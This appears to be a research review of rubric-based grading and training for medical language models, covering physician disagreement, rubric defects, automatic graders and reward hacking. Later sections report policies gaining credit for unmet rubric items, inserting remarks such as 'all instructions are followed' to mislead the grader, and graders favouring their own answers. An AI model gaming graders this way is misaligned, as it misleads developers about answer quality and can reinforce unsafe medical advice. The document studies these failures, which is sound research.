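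Differences between criteria explain 15.8% of the variance in verdicts. In a separate analysis of whether physicians split, they explained only 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance in three versions of a linear model and 6.9% in a logistic one. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, but physicians may split on them at similar rates. For example, replies might meet one criterion 85% of the time and another 60% of the time, while physicians split on 22% of replies under both. Knowing the criterion would then help predict the verdict but not whether physicians split.

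A share of 3.9% means that a criterion's split rate typically differs from the 22.7% average by about 8 points. Physicians therefore disagree noticeably more on some criteria than on others, but rewriting the most contested ones would leave most of the splits in place. Under almost any criterion, some replies clearly pass, some clearly fail, and physicians disagree about the ones in between.

The kappa of 0.36 overstates the agreement that matters for training. Part of it comes from physicians agreeing that some criteria are easier to meet than others, but GRPO compares replies to the same prompt under the same criteria, so those differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Removing the variance between criteria raises chance agreement to nearly 0.70 and lowers kappa to about 0.26, again as a rough estimate.

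### What makes a split more likely

The odds that experts split on a criterion rose by about 22% with an increase of one standard deviation in the normative share of its text. But a model that also included the criterion's word count and the reply's length had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of variation explained) of only 1.2%.

Missing information matters more. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately classified the uncertainty in the conversation as a group. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of a split in conversations with a given kind of uncertainty to the odds in conversations without uncertainty. The odds are 28.0 to 72.0 when context is missing and 13.2 to 86.8 when there is no uncertainty.

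| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians who disagree about an unsettled treatment can still agree that a reply describes it as unsettled, which may explain why medical ambiguity makes no clear difference to how much they disagree. The confidence interval for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect is still possible. But if a user asks whether a dose is safe without giving the patient's age, one physician may picture an adult and another a child, and they will then judge the same reply differently.

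Missing context may be linked to disagreement partly because physicians split most often on criteria about seeking context, which are probably more common in conversations that lack it. The comparison doesn't seem to adjust for this. The three categories also explain little of the disagreement, with a pseudo-R² of only 3.4%. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless conclude that filling gaps in the conversations would reduce disagreement more than avoiding medically unsettled questions would.

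### Two graders and no second look

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so nearly every split is one against one and doesn't show how physicians in general would divide. The overall split rate fits two very different patterns equally well. If, on each case, 13% of physicians would dissent, two chosen at random would split about 22.6% of the time, and almost every verdict would have a clear majority behind it. If physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, two would split 22.5% of the time, but nearly half of the verdicts would have no majority behind them.

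No physician graded the same case twice, so when two physicians disagreed, they could have held different settled opinions, or one of them could have been inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. They suggest that this kind of inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, but they have no data on HealthBench's physicians to test this.

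The verdicts also cover only the consensus criteria. Experts might agree more about criteria written for a single prompt, and other datasets offer some evidence on this.

### Agreement in other datasets

Several of these studies report agreement as *macro-F1*. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met" verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. If two graders both say "met" with frequency p, the F1 score is p + κ(1 − p) for "met" and (1 − p) + κp for "not met", where κ is kappa. The average is

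macro-F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

Chance agreement therefore gives a macro-F1 of 0.5, and a macro-F1 of 0.7 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4. This conversion allows a comparison between *ClinConsensus* and HealthBench. In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of Chinese physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, graded the same replies by 11 models to 250 cases. With 30 criteria per case, this gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The average macro-F1 was 0.772, or a kappa of about 0.54. Since both groups judged slightly more than half of the criteria met, raw agreement must have been about 77%, almost the same as in HealthBench. Kappa is higher than in HealthBench because evenly divided verdicts lower chance agreement to about 50%.

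Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.706 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. One low-agreement case concerned a patient with diabetes who had chest tightness and nearly fainted. The groups' macro-F1 was 0.253 on a reply by Claude Opus 4.6, roughly what would result if one group accepted all 30 criteria and the other accepted only ten. The reply gave sensible general advice, but some physicians wanted explicit thresholds for calling an ambulance and an explicit warning against changing medication. Macro-F1 was 0.921 on a reply by Grok 4.1 Fast to the same patient.

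The researchers conclude that physicians disagree about whether implicit advice should count. This is plausible, but the number of graders varied by model, so the teams must have varied too. A strict grader paired with a lenient one could also produce a low agreement figure. The results describe agreement between groups and don't show how much physicians within a group would have differed.

Experts in other fields agreed more often. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade replies by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 law and finance tasks, and kappa was 0.589. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covered physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Two more annotators in the relevant field re-graded 1,127 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.912.

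| Experts and criteria | Reported agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians, general health criteria (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 77.5% of cases | about 0.36 |
| Two groups of physicians, 30 criteria per case (*ClinConsensus*) | macro-F1 0.772 | about 0.54 |
| Legal and finance experts (Akyürek and colleagues) | kappa 0.589 | 0.59 |
| Scientists, finance experts and consultants (Wang and colleagues) | Fleiss' kappa 0.912 | 0.91 |

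The type of item probably explains much of the difference between the top and bottom rows. For a typical item from Wang and colleagues, a grader checks whether a report states that breaching a vaccine fund's liquidity policy could harm the fund's credit rating. Annotators had to write criteria that a grader could apply without seeing the task, which leaves little room for different assumptions about the user. Physicians have to make such assumptions when they judge whether a reply seeks enough context.

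### Whether the item belongs

Experts can agree on verdicts even when the items themselves are poor. Reviewers had marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage before Wang and colleagues had verdicts re-graded. Akyürek and colleagues asked independent experts to assess criteria at the end of the process, and these experts endorsed 93.9% as accurate, well constructed and relevant. By then, a second expert had reviewed and edited each task, and automated checks had screened for badly written criteria. The independent experts were also judging a finished list, and someone writing a list from scratch might choose quite different items.

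In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had two medical experts independently judge 272 criteria written by language models for 17 medical questions. The experts rated each criterion yes or no on four properties.

| Property of the criterion | Experts agreed | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medically valid | 99.3% | 0.496 |
| Tests only one thing | 90.1% | 0.573 |
| Clinically relevant | 93.0% | 0.475 |
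| Not redundant | 93.0% | 0.357 |
| All four | 80.9% | 0.463 |

Relevance comes closest to measuring whether an item belongs, because the experts judged whether meeting the criterion would materially improve the answer. The published percentages imply that one expert rejected 19 criteria as irrelevant and the other rejected 20, but that both rejected only ten of the same criteria. The experts agreed on 93% of criteria mainly because they both approved nearly everything. For validity, each expert rejected two criteria, and they had only one in common, so the kappa for validity depends on a handful of judgments.

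Zhu and colleagues also tested whether criteria with wider support make a better reward, but the support came from language models, not experts. Three models each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question, and a fourth kept only those that all three supported. The researchers then trained a small model on 5,166 prompts with these "consensus" criteria, and three others on the same prompts, each with criteria from a single model.

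The model trained with consensus criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, while the models trained with single-source criteria scored 23.6 to 26.0. Its average over six medical benchmarks was 49.3, compared with 47.5 to 48.9 for the others, so most of its advantage came from HealthBench-Hard, the one benchmark that also scores replies by criteria. It scored only 45.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, while the other three models scored 80.6 to 82.8.

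Each version had a single training run, and the fourth model also removed errors and rewrote criteria, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, requiring unanimity also removes useful criteria that only one model produced. Three models can also make the same mistake. A panel of physicians that kept only unanimous items would have the same problems.

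### A grader that agrees with physicians

Developers often justify an automatic grader by comparing its agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries against HealthBench rubrics. On 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 with physicians was 0.707, while the physicians' macro-F1 with one another was 0.681. OpenAI had originally reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

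The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 judges better than a physician. Suppose each physician gives the verdict that most physicians would give 87% of the time and independently departs from it 13% of the time. Two physicians then agree with probability

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

A grader that always gave the majority verdict would agree with each physician 87% of the time, well above the 77% agreement between physicians, because it would never depart from the majority. If GPT-4.1 marks items "met" about as often as physicians do, its macro-F1 corresponds to about 79% agreement. It could reach that by departing from the majority on 10% of cases, compared with 13% for physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas offer a similar explanation for another medical benchmark, where the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a jury of language models and 0.43 among clinicians.

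The majority can also be wrong. If most physicians miss an outdated dose in a reply, a grader that catches it will score worse on this measure than one that misses it too.

Results in *ClinConsensus* give further reason to doubt that agreement measures medical judgment. Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, agreed with the two groups of physicians about as well as the groups agreed with each other. Its average macro-F1 was 0.777, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1, a much more capable model. After training on physicians' verdicts, Qwen3-8B reached 0.826. Those verdicts were on other models' replies, but apparently to the same 250 cases, so it may have learned how physicians tended to interpret those particular criteria.

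Which grader scores higher can depend on the measure. In the comparison by Akyürek and colleagues, o4-mini's kappa with the experts was 0.603, slightly above the experts' 0.589 with each other, but its macro-F1 was 0.801, slightly below their 0.813.

### One verdict for a split case

A rubric reward can't reflect an even split among experts over an item, because the grader can only return true or false. In the fever example, a reply that named the warning signs, used plain language and recommended aspirin scored 5/18, or 0.28. Suppose physicians were evenly divided on whether its mention of the warning signs was specific enough. If the grader accepts the mention, the score is still 0.28. If it doesn't, the reply loses 10 points and scores -0.28. Half credit, which the grader can't give, would make the score 0.

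A consistent grader decides such cases the same way each time, so the policy learns to follow its interpretation. If the grader decided them at random, the errors would partly cancel out over many replies. In *ClinConsensus*, GPT-5.1 judged 36.9% of the criteria met, while the two groups of physicians judged 51.0% and 54.3% met. A policy trained with this grader would probably learn to state explicitly what many physicians would accept as implied.

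Disagreement on single items can have a large effect on the whole score. Suppose a rubric has 11 equally weighted items and two physicians split on each with probability 0.225, independently of the other items. Their verdicts on one item then differ by 0, 1 or -1, with a variance of 0.225, so the difference between their total scores has a standard deviation of about 1.6 items, or 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two physicians could therefore rank two replies differently when the scores are a tenth apart, and GRPO would then reinforce different replies depending on whose verdicts it used. The true standard deviation could be smaller if physicians disagree less on prompt-specific items, or larger if splits cluster within a reply, as they did for the patient with diabetes.

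Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every physician's label, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. A training reward could use those labels to give partial credit. But the model being trained keeps writing new replies that no physician has graded, so a developer would have to predict where physicians would disagree. The researchers tried to predict disagreement from simple features, such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion, and from numerical representations of the full text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the simple features scored 0.58 and the full text 0.485, so neither method worked well enough to identify which verdicts deserve partial credit.

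## What do expert-written rubrics leave out or word badly?

A rubric could measure answers badly even if physicians agreed on every verdict, because some items might be poorly worded or an important one might be missing. Before using an exam or questionnaire, test designers check it for such faults, and researchers have recently begun to check rubrics for language models in the same way.

### Nine kinds of defect

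*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the defects that three experts found in 85 rubrics for general requests, code, creative writing and research reports. The experts first wrote free-form criticisms, which GPT-5.2 grouped into candidate categories. They then worked through the rubrics in four batches, revising the categories after each, until they found no new kinds of defect. The current version has nine categories.

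The examples in the table are invented. In them, a parent has asked how much paracetamol to give a child with a fever and whether it is safe to give ibuprofen as well.

| Defect | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subjective language: a word of praise or blame with nothing to pin it down | "Gives appropriate safety advice" |
| Ungrounded verification: a checkable fact without the information needed to check it | "The dose is correct", with no dose stated |
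| Non-atomic (bundled) item: several requirements share one verdict | "Gives the dose, names the warning signs and asks about other medicines" |
| Missing criterion: nothing covers part of the request | No item mentions ibuprofen |
| Rigid item: stricter than the request calls for | "Recommends an ear thermometer" |
| Redundant items: two items reward the same thing | "Says when to seek urgent care" and "names the signs that need urgent care" |
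| Hackable item: a reply can earn the points without being any better | "Lists at least eight warning signs", relevant or not |
| Misaligned item: grades the wrong thing or assumes something false | "Recommends a suitable antibiotic", though nothing suggests a bacterial infection |
| Miscalibrated weights: minor points can make up for a major failure | 8 points for a sympathetic tone, 2 for the right dose |

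Subjective, ungrounded and bundled items mainly reduce reliability, because two graders can reasonably reach different verdicts on the same reply. The other defects reduce validity. Fixing one defect can create another. For example, replacing the subjective word "clearly" with a requirement that the reply's first sentence say to call an ambulance made the item too rigid.

People and language models seem to make different mistakes when they write rubrics. The experts marked 63.2% of the human-written rubrics as misaligned or too rigid, compared with 20.0% of the model-written ones. The model-written rubrics more often had subjective wording (86.7% against 52.6%) and bundled items (60.0% against 26.3%). These percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so the exact sizes of the differences are unreliable.

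### Damaging rubrics on purpose

To test whether the defects leave measurable traces, Qi and colleagues made 720 damaged copies of 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. Each copy had one kind of defect in roughly a quarter, half or three-quarters of its items. To make an item hackable, for example, a language model replaced its substantive requirement with one that is easy to fake, such as including a keyword or reaching a minimum length.

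They then computed 17 measures for every rubric. One of the most informative was the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of N raters judges whether each item is essential. If n of them say it is, the ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

It runs from -1, if nobody considers the item essential, to 1, if everybody does. With five raters, an item that four consider essential gets 0.6. In this study, GPT-5.5 played the raters, taking the roles of five professionals for each task. For a review of how ambulance crews had handled heart attacks, the roles included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor.

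A simple statistical classifier using the 17 measures identified the inserted defect 75.0% of the time. A strong language model asked to name the defect directly was right 56.7% of the time, and guessing among the eight kinds of defect in this test would be right 12.5% of the time. Real rubrics are probably harder to diagnose because they can have several subtle defects at once.

When the researchers bundled pairs of items, the average relevance of an item went up because a bundled item relates to more of the task. A developer who selects automatically generated rubrics for high average relevance would therefore tend to get more bundled items.

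Qi and colleagues studied the ninth defect, miscalibrated weights, separately because changing the weights doesn't change the text of any item. They compared the experts' original weights with the panel's ratings of how necessary each item was. The correlation averaged only 0.195, and it was negative in ten of the 48 rubrics where they could calculate it, meaning that items the panel rated less necessary tended to carry more points. There is little evidence on experts' weights, and this result depends on a language model's opinion of what is necessary, so a cardiologist might agree with the original weights instead.

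### An audit of three clinical benchmarks

Dixit and Hosseini looked for these defects in medical rubrics, using an earlier version of the taxonomy. That version puts misaligned and rigid items in one category and has no category for weights. It also has a "low signal" category for rubrics that would give good and bad answers nearly the same score.

They audited three benchmarks:

- HealthBench Professional, with 525 clinicians' conversations and 1,135 physician-written criteria
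- LiveMedBench, with 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria
- MentalHealthBench, with 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 expert-written criteria

Dixit and Hosseini used a language model to detect faults in rubrics. It read each criterion separately for faults of wording, then each whole rubric for faults such as missing criteria. On HealthBench Professional, they compared the labels from GPT-5.4, their main detector, with those that a majority of five detectors supported.

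| Defect on HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five detectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Bundled | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing a criterion | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

The defect rates depend heavily on which model is used to detect the defects. The share of rubrics labelled hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, and the share labelled low signal from 12.4% to 89.7%. Two models typically agreed only slightly better than chance about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the defect. The same models had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.88 when they graded replies, so models can apply an item consistently while disagreeing about whether it is a good item.

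No physician checked the labels, which matters most for the 65.4% of criteria labelled misaligned or rigid. Under the taxonomy, an item is too rigid if it demands something the prompt neither asks for nor reasonably implies. But part of a physician's job is to raise what the patient didn't know to ask about. A parent who asks about a dose may not think to ask about warning signs, for example. A detector with less medical knowledge than the rubric's author could label an item about those signs too rigid, so some of these labels may be wrong.

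The figure for missing criteria is easier to believe, because HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation, and in most clinical conversations a good response has to do more than two things.

Detectors can also overlook defects. In MentalHealthBench, 12% of the criteria contain the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", but two detectors labelled only about 6% of those criteria as bundled. They may have missed the bundling, or they may have treated it as harmless because the criteria state clearly how to combine the parts.

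### What happened when researchers split the bundles

Dixit and Hosseini tested whether bundling several criteria into one item affects scores. They split each bundled item worth P points into N items worth P/N points each. For example, a 9-point item that lists three warning signs in a child with a fever (blue lips, a stiff neck and a rash that doesn't fade under pressure) would become three items worth 3 points each. The same grader then scored the same replies again.

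| Signs the reply names | "At least one of" | "All of" | Three separate items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Two | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Three | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Splitting an "at least one of" item can only lower a score, and splitting an "all of" item can only raise it. For penalties, the directions reverse. These opposite predictions make the test more convincing, because a grader that had become stricter would have lowered both kinds of score.

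The results on HealthBench Professional matched the predictions. In conversations with an "at least one of" item, splitting lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 percentage points, depending on the answering model and the grader. In conversations with an "all of" item, it raised the average by 18.9 points. Over the whole benchmark, splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change their ranking.

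Splitting "at least one of" items changed LiveMedBench scores by less than one point. On MentalHealthBench, splitting mostly raised scores, by up to 1.75 points, because 53% of its "at least one of" items are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional.

An unchanged ranking is less reassuring for a reward than for a benchmark, because GRPO compares replies to a single prompt. Effects that cancel out across hundreds of conversations can still change what the policy learns from each one. Unless the "at least one of" item is split, a reply that names one warning sign ties with a reply that names all three.

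Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing separate items instead of bundled ones, but they accept that a physician may have meant "at least one". If an item lists three equally good ways to cool a child's room, a parent needs only one of them. Splitting that item would reward a reply for listing all three, which would make the rubric easier to exploit. Only bundling was tested for its effect on scores. For the other defects, the audit reports only how often they occur.

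### Errors that leave the score unchanged

The effect of a missing criterion is clearest when an answer contains a dangerous mistake that no item mentions. Farrow and colleagues measured how often this happens by inserting errors into answers and grading both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and another model added a single error to each without changing the rest of the text. The second model couldn't see the rubric, so it couldn't deliberately choose errors that the rubric didn't cover.

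The 13 kinds of error included telling patients to seek care too soon or too late, wrong diagnoses, treatments that contradict the evidence, missed contraindications, invented studies, omitted steps, unsupported extra diagnoses and overconfidence. Some errors changed a single number, such as a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors, read a sample of 117 pairs from HealthBench. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

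On HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the two answers most often tied, and sometimes the answer with the error scored higher. The researchers summarize the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs where the original scores higher plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 means the scores favour neither version. HealthBench did best, with 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional, which has two criteria per conversation, was close to 0.5.

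The original won most of the time for only three of the 13 kinds of error. For six others, the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Rubrics often covered wrong treatments and failures to send a patient to hospital, which a physician can anticipate. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, although reviewers strongly agreed that they could change a patient's care. When two other graders scored the HealthBench pairs, ties were still the most common result.

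HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria separated the two versions better than its general ones (AUROC 0.61 against 0.54). A separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers suggests why. The results depended strongly on which model did the grading when one general rubric was used for every question, but the gap between weak and strong graders narrowed when the rubrics stated the expected facts, because the graders no longer had to supply them.

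Inserting an error is a severe test of a rubric because the rest of the answer stays good. In practice, an answer with a wrong dose may also leave out important advice and lose points for that. But a similar case can arise in GRPO, when two otherwise good replies in a group differ only in that one gives a dangerous dose. If the rubric gives them equal scores, training reinforces both equally.

### Why a rubric can't list every false statement

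A physician can list most of what a reply about a child's fever should contain, because there are perhaps a dozen important points, but there is no comparable list of what it should not contain.

One rubric item is often enough to check a fact the physician expects. For a child with a fever, "Gives a paracetamol dose of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram" rules out every wrong dose. But the reply may also claim, falsely, that rubbing the child with alcohol is a safe way to lower the fever. If the physician adds a penalty for that claim, the next reply may recommend honey for a six-month-old baby or cite a study that doesn't exist. Each new reply can make claims that nobody considered when writing the rubric, and it can still meet every item that rewards correct content, however many false claims it contains.

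The physician could instead write "contains no false medical statements". This covers any medical falsehood, but the grader has to recognize it using its own knowledge, as it would without a rubric. Farrow and colleagues describe a trade-off between coverage and specificity. A specific item gives the grader a fact to check but covers little else.

They tried two ways around the problem. One was to add a rubric item for each of their 13 kinds of error. This caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The grader also had an advantage because the added items listed the kinds of error to look for.

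The other method was to break answers into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each. In 380 pairs where the rubric had produced a tie, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody checked those claims independently, so some may have been false.

### A careful way to write criteria

Some defects in rubrics are avoidable. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually strict procedure for writing criteria. In this Chinese-language benchmark, models answer questions about guidelines and interpret patient cases, some of them built from real laboratory reports.

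Of the fourteen clinicians, two set the scope and the rules, seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour, so the writers split composite judgments into parts. They could not score the same medical claim twice within a case. A criterion's wording had to match the strength of its evidence, so a finding that is only "suggestive of" a disease could not be described as "diagnostic of" it. Weights had to reflect clinical importance and possible harm.

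Every criterion that made a medical claim also needed a link to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook. A language model compared each criterion with its passage and labelled the criterion verified, lacking evidence or not applicable to the patient. The last label could apply if, for instance, a guideline's threshold was for a different age group. Physicians reviewed the findings, revised the criteria and resubmitted them until each had a complete and suitable source.

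These rules directly address bundled, redundant and ungrounded items. They probably also reduce misalignment, because someone has checked that the evidence fits the case. Three physicians who had not written the criteria graded one model's replies to 159 cases. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician's grades with a reference based on the other two physicians' verdicts, and the average kappa was 0.81. This is higher than the rough figure of 0.36 for HealthBench, but agreement with a combined verdict is usually higher than agreement between two individuals. They also didn't test criteria written without the procedure, so it is unclear how much the procedure helped.

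Grading was still subjective when the grader had to judge whether a reply applied the evidence correctly to the patient. The physicians' kappas on those criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.69.

Some criteria also look rigid. To earn points for matching evidence to a laboratory case, a reply had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation. A reply could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose these points because it cited nothing. The ten models earned an average of 16.5% of them, compared with 36.6% of the points for applying the evidence. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. The requirement is reasonable, but nothing in the prompt indicates that a reply needs a source.

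The procedure also didn't stop longer replies from scoring higher. When the researchers asked two models for concise, ordinary or detailed interpretations, scores rose by about 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of the added text was presumably useful, so this doesn't prove that padding raises scores.

The procedure also can't catch errors that the rubrics don't list. The rubrics for laboratory cases include penalties for specific dangerous mistakes, such as altering a reported value or misusing a threshold, and the models avoided an average of 95.5% of the available penalty points. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean only that those mistakes were rare. The audit checks the criteria that physicians submit, so a reply would lose no points for a dangerous claim that none of the fourteen clinicians thought of.

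## How does a policy score higher without answering better?

Training pushes a policy towards any gap in its rubric or grader. The policy can gain points without improving if the grader credits items that its answers don't meet, or if its answers meet the items but get worse in ways that no item covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately.

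### One policy, two graders

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and a second copy on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models, so the results apply only indirectly to expert-written rubrics. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote 16 answers and learned from their scores through GRPO.

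In each subject, medicine and science, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The researchers compared both graders with the majority verdict of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B matched the majority verdict on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Weak graders are still common in training, partly because they cost much less to run.

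The panel, which played no part in training, graded the policy's answers afterwards using the same rubrics and the same way of adding up points as the grader. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from their verdicts on individual items.

### Points for items the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions of the policy saved 25 training steps apart. An item is *newly credited* if the grader accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

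exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited items

Suppose the grader newly credits a reply about a child's fever for naming the warning signs (10 points) and asking for the child's weight (5 points). If all three panel models find that the reply never asks for the weight, the rate is 5/15, or 33%. If only two of them find this, the rate is 0. The researchers calculated the rate over 300 test prompts in each subject.

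| Subject and grader | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new credit went to items that the panel unanimously judged unmet. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

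The starting value of 39% is little guide to what the policy had learned. Before training, in about 10% of its medical verdicts, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority rejected. The untrained model met fewer than a third of the criteria, so those mistakes already made up roughly a third of the credit it received. The rise during training is better evidence of exploitation, but chance could also explain it. Some items gain or lose credit by chance from one version of the policy to the next, and they make up more of the new credit once real improvement slows.

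In the medical run with the weak grader, the scores suggest that the policy got worse late in training. The panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the grader's own score kept rising. The policy's score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277 at step 450. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

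The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Measured against experts' verdicts on 100 medical prompts, the panel models had macro-F1 scores between 0.797 and 0.809. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.802, so it was about as accurate as the panel. When two equally accurate graders disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is right about half the time. Physicians might therefore accept some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong grader's runs. However, the answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models, which hadn't been trained against GPT-OSS-120B. A policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B is more likely to produce answers that it grades incorrectly.

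### How graders are fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 items that a grader had credited but the whole panel had rejected. GPT-5.4 described each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of failure | Share of cases | Item | What the reply contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader accepts part of a compound item | 36.0% | "Gives the dose and the minimum time between doses" | Only the dose |
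| The grader treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | "Explains that aspirin is unsafe for children" | "Stick to paracetamol" |
| The grader accepts a loose match in topic | 29.4% | "Advises urgent care for a rash that doesn't fade under pressure" | "Keep an eye out for rashes" |

In most of the compound cases, an item had two requirements and graders gave full credit to a reply that met only one, although their instructions said an answer must meet every part. A policy can therefore also earn full points for half the content on compound items, which Dixit and Hosseini found in all three clinical benchmarks they audited.

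GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types made up nearly the same shares for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. If the policy had learned to exploit one type of error, that type's share should have grown. The stable shares fit a simpler explanation, that the policy writes more and more text close to the subject of some rubric item, and the graders wrongly accept a fixed mixture of near misses.

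The classification assumes that the grader was wrong each time. GPT-5.4 had to begin every description with "The verifier failed because it", which left no way to record that the panel had been too strict. This matters most when an answer only implies the required content. Physicians in *ClinConsensus* seemed to disagree about whether that is enough, and some would probably accept "stick to paracetamol" as sufficient warning against aspirin.

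A policy can also add text aimed at the grader. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and rewarded an answer only if it met every criterion. In early runs, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into rewarding them.

Two published examples show odd results. A teacher asked for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. After most of the jokes, the policy added a note in brackets on how the joke met the requirements, and it then kept repeating the whole set as a "final" version. Another user wanted a party invitation with only five exclamation marks. After writing the invitation, the policy counted the exclamation marks and rewrote the text repeatedly, but it kept miscounting.

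The second policy was trained with an ordinary Llama 4 Maverick as its grader. A policy trained with a grader that had extra training on human verdicts wrote a normal-looking invitation, though it had ten exclamation marks. He and colleagues give examples of the problem but don't say how often it occurred. They report that adding two criteria, one against self-evaluation and one against cut-off endings, solved it. Unlike a reply with one false sentence about medicine, these answers look wrong at a glance, so a developer who reads a few will notice.

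### When a model grades its own answers

Graders may also be more lenient with answers they wrote themselves. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether this bias, already known from overall ratings, persists when the grader gives only yes-or-no verdicts on single items. They had 12 models answer the same tasks and grade each other.

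Their main measure uses only items that an answer failed. It divides the share of these that a grader wrongly passes in its own answers by the share it wrongly passes in answers by unrelated models. If a grader wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of the others', the ratio is 1.5. With no self-preference, the ratio is 1.

Precisely worded items don't prevent the bias. In one test, the items were unit tests for computer programs, and the grader had to judge whether a program would pass. Each item had a correct answer, yet ten of the 12 models had ratios above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20. It graded 97% of all items correctly, so it probably marked very few of unrelated models' failures as passes, and a modest number of such errors on its own programs could produce a large ratio. Its own failures might also have been harder to spot, but when the researchers compared programs of similar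 difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

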